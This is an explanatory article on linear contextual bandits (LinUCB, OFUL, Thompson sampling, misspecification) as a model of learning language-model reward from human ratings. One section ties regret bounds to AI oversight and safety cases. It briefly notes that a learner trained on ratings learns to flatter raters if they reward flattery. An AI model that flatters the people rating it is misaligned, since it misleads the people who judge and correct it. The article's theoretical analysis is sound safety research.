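# Linear contextual bandits over learned embeddings as a model of language-model reward

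## The problem: learning what people prefer from feedback on a few outputs

A linear contextual bandit is a mathematical model of learning by trial and error. On each of many rounds, a learner sees some information about the situation, picks one option and observes the reward for that option but not for the others. "Linear" means that the average reward of an option is assumed to be a weighted sum of numbers that describe it. An early use was choosing which news article to show a visitor to a website. More recently, researchers have applied the model to language models, where the options are the texts a model could write, the numbers come from inside a neural network, and the reward is a person's judgment of the text. Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, so anyone who trains a model on them has to generalize from a few outputs to all the rest.

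### One round

A user sends a prompt, x, and the model returns an output, y. A person reads y and rates it, say 1 if it helped and 0 if it did not. Then the next prompt arrives. Nobody rates the other outputs the model could have given to x, and x may never come up again.

This is a contextual bandit, a repeated choice in which the learner sees a context (the prompt), picks one action (the output) and observes feedback on that action only. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) models article recommendation on the Yahoo front page this way. The context is the visitor, the actions are the articles in the editors' current pool, and the reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) gives the example of a doctor who reads a patient's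 history, prescribes one treatment and never learns how the others would have worked.

The usual measure of performance is regret, the total reward lost over T rounds compared with always choosing the best action for each context. Suppose the best available answer to each of 100 prompts would satisfy the user 80% of the time, but the answers given satisfy the user only 70% of the time. The regret over those 100 rounds is 10. Regret counts every mistake, so choosing well in later rounds does not cancel earlier losses. The aim is for regret to grow more slowly than T, which means that the average loss per round shrinks toward zero.

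A learner that sees feedback only on the action it chooses can settle permanently on a worse one. Foster and Rakhlin give an example with two actions. The first always gives a reward of ½, while the second gives 1 with probability ¾ and 0 otherwise, so the second is better on average. The learner tries each action once and then always takes the one with the higher average observed reward. With probability ¼, the second action gives 0 on its first trial. The learner then never tries it again, so it never corrects its estimate and loses an average of ¼ in reward on every later round. The learner can avoid this by exploring, which means deliberately choosing actions whose value is still uncertain, but exploring also loses some reward.

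### Why unrelated outputs are hopeless

If a rating of one of K actions carries no information about the others, the best regret that any algorithm can guarantee over T rounds is of order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors. For ten news articles and a million visits, that is roughly 3,000 lost clicks out of a possible million, which is excellent.

Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and outputs 100 tokens long, K is 50,000 to the power of 100, or about 10^470. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the total loss over T rounds is at most T, and √(KT) is smaller than T only when T exceeds K. The bound is therefore uninformative for about the first 10^470 rounds. Nearly all of those outputs are gibberish, but excluding the gibberish does not help much, because ten sensible choices for each token still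 leave 10^100 outputs. These counts are for a single prompt, and treating each prompt as a separate problem multiplies K by the number of prompts.

The narrow feedback causes more of the difficulty than the number of outputs does. If a rater could score every possible output in each round, regret would grow only with the logarithm of K, the number of outputs. The problem would then be manageable, since the natural logarithm of 10^470 is about 1,080. When the rater scores only one output per round, regret grows with K itself.

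*Tokenized Bandit for LLM Decoding and Alignment* (Shin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for text. In its setting, the learner builds an output token by token, cannot take a token back, and receives one noisy rating when the text is complete. With no assumption about how ratings relate to texts, the difficulty of learning grows exponentially with the maximum length for any algorithm.

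### The linear assumption and what it buys

An embedding, written φ(x, y), is a list of d numbers that represents prompt x together with output y. The linear assumption is that one fixed list of d weights, θ, turns any embedding into the expected reward:

E[reward | x, y] = θ·φ(x, y) = θ₁φ₁(x, y) + … + θ_dφ_d(x, y)

The learner knows φ and has to learn θ. The same θ applies to all prompts and outputs, so the learner needs less feedback than if it had to learn the reward of each output separately.

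For example, suppose d = 2 and three outputs have the embeddings A = (1, 0), B = (0.8, 0.6) and C = (0, 1). If ratings of A average 0.9 and ratings of C average 0.2, then θ = (0.9, 0.2), and the expected reward of B is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.84, although nobody has rated B. Ratings of A alone would narrow B down to 0.72 plus 0.6 times the unknown second weight, because the two embeddings point in similar directions, but would give no information about C. In general, if ratings had no noise, d ratings of outputs with linearly independent embeddings would determine every weight, and therefore the reward of all 10^470 outputs to every prompt. Real ratings are noisy, so a learner needs many more than d of them, but the number depends on d, which is perhaps a few thousand, and not on K. Algorithms from LinUCB onward use this to get regret bounds that depend on the number of features instead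 of the number of actions.

How strong the linearity assumption is depends on the embedding. Any reward function is linear in an embedding that gives each pair of prompt and output its own coordinate, set to 1 for that pair and 0 for every other, with the rewards as weights. But then d is as large as the number of pairs, and a rating of one pair gives no information about the others. The assumption restricts the reward function only when d is modest and φ is fixed in advance.

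A linear reward can fail to fit ordinary preferences if the embedding lacks the right coordinates. Suppose that one coordinate of φ is the length of the output and that no other coordinate depends on length. The reward can then only rise or fall steadily with length, so it cannot fit readers who dislike both curt and long-winded answers. Fitting them would require another coordinate for something like closeness to the right length. Similarly, a block of code is welcome after a programming question but out of place after news of a bereavement, and a single weight on "contains code" cannot fit both cases. φ therefore has to represent the prompt and the output together, so that some coordinate can stand for code that the user asked for.

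Linearity also leaves a search problem. Even if we knew θ exactly, we would still have to find the highest-scoring output among 10^470. Shin and colleagues get around this with two further assumptions: the difference in value between two texts of equal length does not grow when the same token is added to both, and a single wrong token causes little loss at the moment it is chosen. They can then choose tokens greedily, one at a time, with regret that grows in proportion to the length of the output and, up to a logarithmic factor, to √T. The first assumption can fail. If the correct answer is 17, the drafts "1" and "2" are equally wrong, but adding a 7 to both makes one of them right. The procedure also calls the embedding function on the order of once per vocabulary item per position, or about five million times for a 100-token output. Sampling a handful of outputs from the language model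 and choosing among those takes less computation. The definition of a contextual bandit permits this, since the set of actions may change from round to round, as Yahoo's pool of articles did. Regret then measures the loss against the best output in each handful, which may be much worse than the best possible output.

### Where the embeddings come from

When a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a vector, called a hidden state, for every token. A common embedding of a prompt and its output is the last layer's hidden state at the final token of the combined text. In a model that processes text from left to right, only the hidden state at that position can depend on the whole text. One can also average the hidden states over all the tokens, or use a separate text-embedding model, a network built to give one vector per text, with texts of similar meaning close together.

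Foster and Rakhlin note that the proofs require only that φ be fixed and known. Whether the linear assumption is true, however, depends heavily on what the network learned before its embeddings were extracted. A frozen embedding comes from a model that never trained on the preference data in question and is not updated. If human judgments turn out to be nearly linear in such an embedding, that is a discovery, because nobody arranged the coordinates to fit those judgments. A preference-trained embedding comes from a network that learned to predict preferences, so its training pushed the coordinates toward a layout in which a weighted sum can predict them.

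Preference-trained embeddings are already widely used in the reward models of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers train a reward model to predict which outputs people prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives code for the usual reward model, which is a language model with a small linear layer, the reward head, that turns the hidden state at the last token into a single score. The score is therefore a linear function of the model's last embedding. This design is no evidence that people's judgments are linear, because the layers below the head can do as much nonlinear computation as they need to. The embedding φ also changes while the whole network trains, so the bandit proofs apply only if developers freeze the layers below the head and train the head alone.

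Reward models mostly learn from comparisons, in which a person sees two outputs and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, the standard link between comparisons and rewards, assumes that the probability of preferring y₁ to y₂ is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where r is the reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change these probabilities. Training adjusts r to maximize the probability of the choices people made. When r is linear, the difference in rewards is θ·(φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂)), and fitting θ becomes an ordinary logistic regression on differences between embeddings.

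### Regret as a statement about safety

Regret is a natural measure for a news site, where one bad recommendation loses a click. Whether it is also the right measure for overseeing a powerful AI system depends on how much harm a single mistake can do. In *Low-stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2021) describes the case where regret is the right measure. A situation is low-stakes if average behavior over a long period matters but no small number of decisions matters much, and if the developers can collect new data and retrain the system well before its mistakes add up to anything irreversible.

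In Christiano's formal version, ρ is the most that any single decision can change the total value of the outcome, assuming the system behaves well afterward, and k is the delay, in decisions, before data from one decision can influence a later one. The goal is a total value within order ρk√T of what a fully aligned system would achieve over T decisions. Because each decision is valued as though good behavior follows it, the total shortfall is exactly the sum of the losses from each decision, which is a regret. If k is 100, then ignoring constants, the permitted shortfall is 10% of the worst possible shortfall after a million decisions and 1% after 100 million. If the kinds of input change along the way, the system does badly on the new ones until retraining catches up, and the bound already includes these losses.

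Christiano could offer only a heuristic argument that ordinary training of neural networks meets such a bound, because the proof needs a convex loss and a neural network's loss is not convex. Linear rewards on a fixed embedding have proven √T bounds, which is much of their appeal for oversight.

Christiano's argument assumes a perfect objective, though, while a bandit learns only from ratings. If raters reward flattery, a learner with low regret quickly learns to flatter them. Christiano also warns that a low-stakes world can go badly wrong in thousands of small steps, none of which people understand.

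In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) use this idea to outline an argument a company could make for the safety of an AI agent that does research in an offline data center. The agent works for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends back a report, after which the data center is reset. Continued training is supposed to keep the agent's share of wrong answers below some level. The developers then have to show that errors at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome, even if each error is the most harmful one possible. Buhl and colleagues state that the training step fails where a few errors can do great harm.

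A regret bound does not protect against catastrophic mistakes. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that regret which grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, allows arbitrarily bad mistakes, provided the average loss tends to zero. Bandit proofs typically assume rewards between 0 and 1, which hides this problem. Rescaling so that a loss of 1 represents a catastrophe does not help, because a regret of 1,000 over a million rounds then allows a thousand catastrophes. Exploration adds to the danger, since a learner that tries actions to find out what they do will eventually try a fatal one. Plaut and colleagues replace the sum of rewards with the product of each round's chance of avoiding catastrophe, and let the learner ask a mentor for help. Even so, they prove that in general an algorithm either keeps asking at a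 constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. To do better, they have to assume that the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn.

Where mistakes do little harm and the ratings can be trusted, the case for the linear model depends on how close human judgments are to a linear function of an embedding, and on how much the remaining gap, which theorists call misspecification, adds to the regret bound.

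## LinUCB, OFUL and regret that depends on the number of features, 2002 to 2013

Between 2002 and 2013, researchers worked out how well a learner can do when the linear assumption holds exactly. Regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, T, and with the number of features, d. It either doesn't depend on the number of possible actions, K, or depends only on the logarithm of K.

### Optimism, and the d√T limit

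Most of the algorithms use optimism. For each action, the learner computes the highest expected reward that is still plausible given the data, then takes the action with the highest value. The learner loses nothing if that action is good, and if it is bad, the rating lowers the plausible reward of that action and of similar ones. The learner does not abandon a good action after one unlucky trial, because a high average reward is still plausible after a single trial.

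Auer (2002), in *Using Confidence Bounds for Exploitation-Exploration Trade-Offs*, applied this idea to rewards that are linear in known features. The best earlier bound on regret over T rounds grew as T^(3/4), while Auer's grows as √T. For a million rounds, ignoring constants, this lowers the bound from about 32,000 to 1,000.

Auer's analysis covers a finite list of actions. In 2008, Varsha Dani, Thomas Hayes and Sham Kakade extended the approach to infinite action sets, with regret of order d√T up to logarithmic factors. They also proved that no algorithm can guarantee regret of a lower order when the action set is rich enough.

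In a standard construction that shows where this limit comes from, each action is a list of d plus or minus signs, and each weight is either +1/√T or −1/√T. A wrong sign on one coordinate adds 2/√T to the regret in that round. If the noise in a rating has size 1, the learner needs on the order of T ratings to tell a weight's two possible values apart, so it gets each sign wrong in a constant share of the rounds. The regret is therefore about √T per coordinate and d√T in total.

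Theorists are still tightening the result. *Linear Bandits on Ellipsoids* (Zhang, Hadiji and Combes, 2025) gives the first algorithm that provably matches the lower bound on regret, up to a constant, when the actions fill an ellipsoid. That bound is of order dσ√T for large T, where σ is the size of the noise. Halving the noise in raters' judgments therefore cuts the number of ratings needed for a given average regret to a quarter.

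### LinUCB step by step

Li and colleagues introduced LinUCB, short for "linear upper confidence bound", in their 2010 work on Yahoo news. The learner keeps a d × d matrix V, which starts as λ times the identity matrix I, and a vector b, which starts at zero. Here λ is a small positive constant, usually 1. Each round has four steps.

1. Estimate the weights as θ̂ = V⁻¹b. This is ridge regression, which minimizes the squared error on past ratings plus λ times the squared length of the weight vector. The penalty keeps the estimate near zero in directions with no data.
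2. Give each available action the score θ̂·φ + β√(φᵀV⁻¹φ), where φ is its embedding.
3. Take the action with the highest score and observe its reward r.
4. Add φφᵀ to V and rφ to b.

The matrix V is λI + Σφφᵀ, where the sum runs over the embeddings φ of all the actions taken so far. The elliptical bonus is β√(φᵀV⁻¹φ), where β sets how much the learner explores. Because V is small in directions that the data cover poorly, the bonus is large when φ points in one of them. Foster and Rakhlin note that if every action has its own coordinate and λ = 1, the bonus for an action tried n times is β/√(n + 1), much like the bonus in bandits without features.

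Suppose d = 2, λ = 1, and the learner has seen the embedding (1, 0) four times, with an average reward of 0.5. Then V is the diagonal matrix with entries 5 and 1, b = (2, 0), and θ̂ = (0.4, 0). The learner now has to choose among three outputs.

| Embedding | Estimated reward | √(φᵀV⁻¹φ) | Score, β = 1 | Score, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| (0, 1) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
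| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.24 | 0.84 | 1.08 | 0.45 |

With β = 1, the learner picks (0.6, 0.8), which has a moderate estimated reward and lies mostly in the unexplored direction. With β = 0.25, it stays with (1, 0), which it has already explored.

Suppose β = 1 and the rater gives the chosen output a 1. The estimate becomes θ̂ = (0.45, 0.36), which is evidence that the second feature increases the reward. The uncertainty √(φᵀV⁻¹φ) of the output (0, 1) falls from 1.00 to 0.79, although nobody has rated that output.

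### The Yahoo test

A live test of a new algorithm risks annoying visitors, so Li and colleagues replayed old traffic. In May 2009, Yahoo had shown some visitors articles drawn uniformly at random from the editors' pool and logged their clicks. The evaluator steps through the log and runs the algorithm on each visit. If the algorithm picks the article the visitor saw, the evaluator counts the visit and updates the algorithm with whether the visitor clicked. Otherwise it discards the visit.

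Because the logged articles were chosen at random, the matching visits are a fair sample of what the algorithm would have seen live. With a pool of K articles, however, only one visit in K matches on average, and the rest are discarded. A follow-up paper, *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2011), compared replay with live tests of several algorithms and found the replay estimates accurate. The method does not carry over to free-form text, because a language model would almost never produce exactly the output in the log.

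The 2010 test used over 33 million events. LinUCB earned 12.5% more clicks than a baseline bandit that ignored who the visitor was. The baseline usually showed the article with the best click rate so far and otherwise picked at random. Most of LinUCB's gain came from using information about the visitor rather than from the elliptical bonus, since the same linear model gained 10.8% with random exploration in place of the bonus. An optimistic bandit with no features, run separately for each of five visitor groups, gained 11.6%.

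These percentages are for a "deployment" share of the traffic, on which the site exploits what the algorithm has learned elsewhere. The bonus mattered much more on the learning traffic, where regret is measured. LinUCB gained 24.2% there, while the linear model with random exploration lost 1.2%.

The winning version of LinUCB learned separate weights for each article, so it learned nothing about the others from a click on one article. A hybrid version added weights that all articles shared. With the full data, the hybrid gained 8.4%, less than the winning version. When the algorithms could learn from only 1% of the data, the hybrid gained 20.1%, compared with 12.0% for separate weights. A language model is much closer to the sparse case, because almost no output gets more than one rating.

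Li and colleagues derived the visitor and article features from earlier click data. They fitted a model of click probability to traffic from September 2008, used it to sort visitors into five clusters by taste, and described each visitor by five degrees of membership and a constant. The features therefore resembled an embedding trained on preferences and frozen before the test. The gain is evidence that linear bandits work well on such features, but not that clicks are linear in features learned without click data.

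### The missing proof

LinUCB worked, but its guarantee relied on standard error bounds for regression, which assume that noise in the ratings did not influence which inputs the statistician collected. A bandit breaks this assumption. After an unluckily low rating, the learner avoids similar outputs, so the error stays in the data, while an unluckily high rating leads to more trials that correct it. In 2011, Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári pointed out in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* that several earlier papers, including that of Li and colleagues, had overlooked this problem.

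Chu, Li and colleagues avoided this problem in *Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoff Functions* (2011) by changing the algorithm. Their variant, SupLinUCB, adapts a technique of Auer's. It divides the ratings among about log T stages and estimates θ separately in each.

Every round starts at stage one with all K candidates. If the stage's estimate for some candidate is too uncertain, the learner picks that candidate and adds the rating to that stage's data. If all the estimates are precise enough, the learner drops the candidates that are clearly worse than the best and moves the rest to the next stage, where estimates must be twice as precise. Once every remaining uncertainty is below 1/√T, the learner picks the candidate with the highest score and doesn't add the rating to any stage's data. Whether a rating enters a stage's data can depend on embeddings and on ratings from other stages,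 but never on the ratings within that stage. The noise within each stage therefore stays independent, and the standard error bounds apply.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of SupLinUCB is of order √(dT ln³(KT ln(T)/δ)), or √(dT) times (log K)^1.5 if we ignore logarithmic factors in T and δ. Later analyses of staged algorithms reduced this to order √(dT log K), again ignoring factors logarithmic in T. For small K, this is much smaller than d√T. The staged proof needs accurate estimates only for the K available candidates, which requires a β of about √(log K), while accuracy in all directions at once requires a β of about √d.

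Chu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below order √(dT) when T is at least d². They split the rounds into about d/2 groups, each with its own choice between two nearly equal actions. Ratings from one group don't help in the others, so the learner has to solve d/2 small problems with 2T/d rounds each. Each problem adds regret of about √(T/d), for a total of order √(dT). In the construction behind the d√T limit, by contrast, every round involves all d weights together. There are 2^d actions, so log K is proportional to d and √(dT log K) is of order d√T, which is consistent with that limit.

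### OFUL and the confidence ellipsoid

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues kept the simple algorithm and repaired the statistics. Their version is OFUL, for "optimism in the face of uncertainty, linear". The learner maintains a confidence ellipsoid, the set of all weight vectors θ that satisfy

√((θ − θ̂)ᵀV(θ − θ̂)) ≤ β

It then searches all pairs of an available action and a weight vector in the ellipsoid for the pair with the highest predicted reward, and takes that action. For a given action, the highest reward over the ellipsoid is θ̂·φ + β√(φᵀV⁻¹φ), so OFUL is LinUCB with a justified value of β:

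β = R√(2 log(√(det V / det λI) / δ)) + √λ·S

Here R bounds the size of the noise (½ for ratings between 0 and 1), S bounds the length of the true weight vector, and det is the determinant. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true θ lies inside the ellipsoid in every round, however the learner chose its actions. The proof tracks the accumulated noise, the sum of each rating's error times its embedding, and measures it relative to V, so that directions with more data may accumulate more noise.

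In the worked case with β = 1, the ellipsoid extends 0.45 on either side of θ̂ along the first axis and 1 along the second. The learner chose (1, 0) with β = 0.25 and (0.6, 0.8) with β = 1. With δ = 0.05 and S = 1, the formula gives β ≈ 2.4, and the learner would choose (0, 1), the output whose reward is most uncertain.

OFUL's ellipsoid is much smaller than the one Dani and colleagues used in 2008. With two features, 10,000 rounds, R = S = λ = 1, embeddings of length at most 1, and a failure probability of one in 10,000, the 2008 formula gives a radius of about 255 and OFUL's gives about 7. The regret bound improves only by a logarithmic factor, but in a two-dimensional simulation OFUL had far lower regret than the older algorithm.

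Even so, the theoretical β is usually too large in practice. Pacchiano, Dann and colleagues (2020), in *Regret Bound Balancing and Elimination for Model Selection in Bandits and RL*, note that practitioners have repeatedly found that smaller values work substantially better, but that too small a value can make regret grow in proportion to T. The Yahoo data show the same tradeoff, since clicks on the learning traffic often rose and then fell as the researchers increased β. Pacchiano and colleagues propose running several copies of the algorithm with different values. Their method divides the rounds so that the copies' presumed regret bounds stay roughly equal, and drops any copy whose rewards are too low for its bound to hold.

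OFUL can revise its choice of weight vector only when det V has grown by a fixed factor, rather than after every rating. It then makes only about log T revisions, and the regret bound stays essentially the same. In one experiment this cut computation by a factor of about 350. Revising less often also suits human raters, who tend to work in batches, because det V depends only on which outputs they rated and not on the ratings.

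### Why the regret is of order d√T

The proof has three steps. To keep the formulas short, let λ = 1, let every embedding have length at most 1, and write w for √(φᵀV⁻¹φ), the uncertainty of the chosen action before its rating comes in.

First, if the true θ lies inside the ellipsoid, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that for every action the estimate θ̂·φ differs from the true expected reward θ·φ by at most β√(φᵀV⁻¹φ). This also requires the reward to be exactly linear, since otherwise there might be no true θ for the ellipsoid to contain.

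The second step is optimism. Let φ* be the embedding of the best action in some round and φ that of the action the learner took. Then

θ·φ* ≤ score of φ* ≤ score of φ = θ̂·φ + βw ≤ θ·φ + 2βw

The first inequality holds because a score is never below the true reward. The second holds because the learner chose the option with the highest score, and the last because the estimate is off by at most βw. The regret in the round is therefore at most 2βw, twice the bonus, so it can be large only when the estimate for the chosen option is very uncertain.

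It remains to show that the learner cannot stay unsure for long. A rating multiplies det V by exactly 1 + w². In the worked case, the output (0.6, 0.8) has w² = 0.712, and its rating raises det V from 5 to 8.56, which is 5 × 1.712. The determinant cannot grow without limit, though. T embeddings of length at most 1 add at most T to the sum of V's eigenvalues, which starts at d. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, and for a given sum the product is largest when they are all equal, so det V is at most (1 + T/d)^d. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that w² ≤ 2 log(1 + w²) when w is at most 1, gives

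Σw² ≤ 2d log(1 + T/d)

This is the elliptic potential lemma. By Cauchy–Schwarz again, the sum of w over T rounds is at most √(T·Σw²), so the total regret is at most 2β√(2dT log(1 + T/d)). Since β is of order √(d log T), this bound is of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors. One factor of √d comes from the width of the ellipsoid and the other from the number of directions the learner has to explore.

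The last step depends on the reward being linear. The learner needs an accurate estimate for its next action, but past data guarantee accuracy only on past actions. With a linear reward, a new embedding either lies in directions that the data already cover or adds a new direction, and only d directions exist. Foster and Rakhlin give an example without this structure where optimism does badly.

In their example, there are N contexts and two actions. One action always earns ½ and the other always earns 0. The learner considers N rival hypotheses, each matching the truth except in one context, where the bad action would earn 1 and the good one 0. Whenever a new context appears, the hypothesis about that context is still plausible, so an optimistic learner tries the bad action. It loses ½ in each of the N contexts without learning anything about the next one.

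### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling explores through random sampling instead of a bonus. *A Survey on Contextual Multi-armed Bandits* (2015) describes a learner that draws one set of weights at random from its current beliefs, takes the action that would be best if those weights were correct, and updates its beliefs with the reward. In the linear case, the beliefs are a bell-shaped distribution centered on θ̂ and widest in the directions with little data.

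In the worked example, a draw might be (0.3, 0.7). The outputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) would then have predicted rewards of 0.30, 0.70 and 0.74, so the learner would choose the third. If the draw were (0.6, −0.5), it would choose (1, 0).

*Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2012; conference version 2013) gave the first guarantees for Thompson sampling with contexts. These guarantees hold even if an adversary picks the contexts in response to the learner's past choices. The regret is at most of order d^1.5·√T, or d√(T log K) if that is smaller. These bounds exceed the d√T limit by factors of √d and √(log K) respectively.

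The extra factor arises because the proof widens the distribution of random draws well beyond the learner's actual uncertainty, so that some draws are optimistic enough. A narrower distribution often performs better in practice but can fail on some problems. *Geometry-Aware Bandit Algorithms* describes a method that monitors the shape of the uncertainty ellipsoid, detects problems on which Thompson sampling, OFUL or a purely greedy learner is performing badly, and corrects the algorithm. The corrected algorithms achieve the best possible order of regret.

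### How many human judgments the bounds require

As before, a regret bound is informative only when it is below T. The bound d√T falls below T once T exceeds d², and √(dT log K) does so once T exceeds d log K. Take an embedding with d = 2,048, a common width for a small language model, and the same 50,000-token vocabulary as before. Ignoring constants and any logarithms of T, the bounds become informative after these numbers of judgments:

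| Bound | 16 candidates per round | All 100-token outputs |
|---|---|---|
| OFUL, d√T | 4.2 million | 4.2 million |
| Later staged algorithms, √(dT log K) | 5,700 | 2.2 million |
| SupLinUCB as first proved, √(dT log³K) | 44,000 | 2.6 trillion |
| Thompson sampling, d√(T log K) | 12 million | 4.5 billion |

All of these are far smaller than the 10^470 rounds that a learner needs without features. With 16 candidates, a company could readily collect the amount of human feedback required under the staged bounds. Over all outputs, log K is roughly half of d, so bounds that use log K are little better than those that use only d.

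The table marks only the point where each bound begins to rule anything out. Getting the average loss per judgment down to 0.1 takes 100 times as many judgments, or about 570,000 for the √(dT log K) bound with 16 candidates. Including the constants and logarithms also raises the numbers considerably. With R = ½, λ = 1, embeddings and weights of length at most 1, and δ = 0.05, the full formula for OFUL falls below T only after about 3.5 billion judgments, instead of 4.2 million. The guarantees are more useful for showing how the need for data grows with d and K than for planning how much to collect. They also describe the worst case. OFUL can do much better if the best action beats the runner-up by at least some fixed margin in every round, since its regret then grows only as a power of log T. Such a margin is rare in text because a good answer usually has paraphrases that are almost as good.

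### Effective dimension

The embeddings of real texts may not use all their coordinates. If embeddings with 2,048 coordinates vary appreciably in only 100 directions, the effective dimension is about 100. The threshold for the d√T bound then falls from 4.2 million judgments to about 10,000, and the threshold for the √(dT log K) bound with 16 candidates falls from 5,700 to about 280.

OFUL benefits from a low effective dimension even if it isn't known in advance. Both β and the sum of squared uncertainties in the proof depend on log det V, not directly on d. When λ = 1, log det V is a sum over directions of log(1 + s), where s is the total squared length of the data in that direction. A direction in which the embeddings hardly vary has s near zero and adds almost nothing. After a million judgments on embeddings of length 1, log det V is about 12,700 if the data spread evenly over 2,048 directions,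 but only about 920 if they spread evenly over 100.

The saving from a low effective dimension depends on whether the directions in which texts differ most are also the ones that matter to raters. Suppose raters care a great deal about subtle errors in medical answers, but such errors shift the embedding only slightly, in a direction that otherwise hardly varies. A linear reward can fit their ratings only with a very large weight on that direction. S, the upper limit on the length of θ, must then be large, which widens the ellipsoid and cancels some or all of the saving.

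### The cost of choosing

These regret bounds do not cover computation. Li and colleagues note that LinUCB's computation per round grows in proportion to the number of actions, because the learner scores each one. With d = 2,048, computing one exploration bonus takes about 4.2 million multiplications, so scoring 16 candidates takes about 67 million. A typical language model of that width needs more than that to produce a single token. Updating V⁻¹ after a rating takes about as much computation as a few bonuses.

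The learner still has to search over all possible outputs. If the score were only θ̂·φ and the embedding were a sum of contributions from each token, the learner could choose the best token for each position separately. The bonus prevents this because it depends on the whole embedding at once, which makes the choices at different positions interact. Thompson sampling avoids this interaction because its score is a weighted sum again after the random draw. But language-model embeddings are not sums over tokens, so a learner using Thompson sampling still has to search for the best output or choose the best of a few sampled candidates.

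## What a small departure from linearity costs, 2017 to 2020

The guarantees for LinUCB and OFUL assume that one weight vector gives the exact expected reward of every output. Human judgments are unlikely to fit any formula that well. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers showed that when the formula is only nearly right, a linear bandit's worst-case loss per round is about √d times the formula's largest error, up to logarithmic factors, and that collecting more data does not reduce it.

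### The misspecification level

The misspecification level, ε, is the largest gap, over all contexts and actions, between the true expected reward and the best linear approximation to it:

ε = min over θ of max over (x, y) of |E[reward | x, y] − θ·φ(x, y)|

In the earlier example, outputs A, B and C have embeddings (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), and A and C have average ratings of 0.9 and 0.2. If the reward were exactly linear, B would average 0.84. If raters instead give B an average of 0.60, no weights fit all three outputs. The best compromise is θ = (0.8, 0.1), which predicts 0.8 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.1 for C. Each prediction is wrong by 0.1, so ε = 0.1.

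ε is measured against average ratings, so it excludes random disagreement among raters but includes error from distinctions that the embedding misses. If a correct proof and a copy with one wrong sign have the same embedding, and raters give them 1 and 0, then ε is at least 0.5, whatever the weights. A single such pair among the 10^470 outputs makes ε this large, even if the linear formula is nearly perfect for all the others.

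### A single exceptional action

Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017) prove in *Misspecified Linear Bandits* that if an algorithm has regret of order d√T on every exactly linear problem, as OFUL does, then its regret grows in proportion to T on some problem where only one action departs from linearity.

The proof starts from an exactly linear problem with one good action, whose reward is close to 1, and a number of poor actions proportional to √T, whose rewards are close to 0. Each trial of a poor action adds about 1 to the regret, so an algorithm with regret d√T can make only about d√T such trials. Some poor action is therefore tried at most a fixed number of times on average, however large T is. For example, if d = 10, T is a million and there are 10,000 poor actions, the algorithm can try poor actions about 10,000 times, so at least one poor action is tried no more than once on average.

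If the reward of that rarely tried action is raised until it is the best action, and nothing else changes, the algorithm receives different data only when it tries that action. With a probability that doesn't shrink as the number of rounds T grows, it keeps choosing the action it mostly chose before and loses a fixed amount of reward in almost every round.

The algorithm fails because it leaves most actions nearly untested, which it must do to achieve d√T regret on linear problems. An algorithm that ignores the features and tests every action avoids this failure, but its regret is of order √(KT), or about 100,000 in the example. Testing every action is impossible with 10^470 outputs.

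OFUL can also fail after trying every action. Ghosh and colleagues give an example with two actions and one feature, equal to 1 for the first action and 2 for the second. Suppose ratings run from −1 to 1 and the actions average −0.9 and −0.5. Once every weight in the confidence ellipsoid is negative, OFUL predicts that the second action is twice as bad as the first. It then chooses the first action in every round and loses an average of 0.4 each time.

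Ghosh and colleagues test for linearity before relying on it. Their algorithm tries d actions repeatedly, fits the weights and predicts the reward of one more action. If the prediction is clearly wrong, the algorithm discards the features and runs an ordinary bandit. This works when almost every action departs from linearity, but if only one does, a test on d + 1 actions will usually miss it.

They also ran the algorithm on Yahoo search data, in which people rated how well documents matched queries on a scale from 0 to 4. They grouped the examples into 500 clusters, treated each cluster as an action and used 50 features. A linear fit missed the clusters' average ratings by 0.15 on average and by 0.67 at worst. OFUL had higher regret than a bandit with no features. The new algorithm correctly stopped using the features when it had 70 trials of each test action, but with 10 trials it kept using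 OFUL and also had high regret.

In the proof, the exceptional action's reward is far from its linear prediction, since it rises from near 0 to the maximum. The theorem therefore does not settle whether a learner does well when every action's reward is close to linear.

### One good action among 8.9 million

In *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2019), Du, Kakade and colleagues showed that a small error on every action can still make learning hopeless. Their result is about reinforcement learning, where the learner makes a sequence of choices before it receives a reward. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, adapted the argument to a bandit with K actions:

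1. Give every action an embedding of length 1, chosen so that the inner product of any two embeddings lies between −ε and ε. The embeddings are then nearly perpendicular to each other.
2. Pick one action at random. Its reward is 1, and the reward of every other action is 0.
3. Let θ be the embedding of the good action. The linear formula then predicts exactly 1 for the good action. For any other action it predicts the inner product of the two embeddings, which is within ε of the true reward of 0.

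The misspecification level is at most ε. But the embeddings were fixed before anyone picked the good action, so they contain no information about which one it is. The learner can only try actions until it finds the one with a reward of 1, which takes (K + 1)/2 trials on average, even with noiseless ratings.

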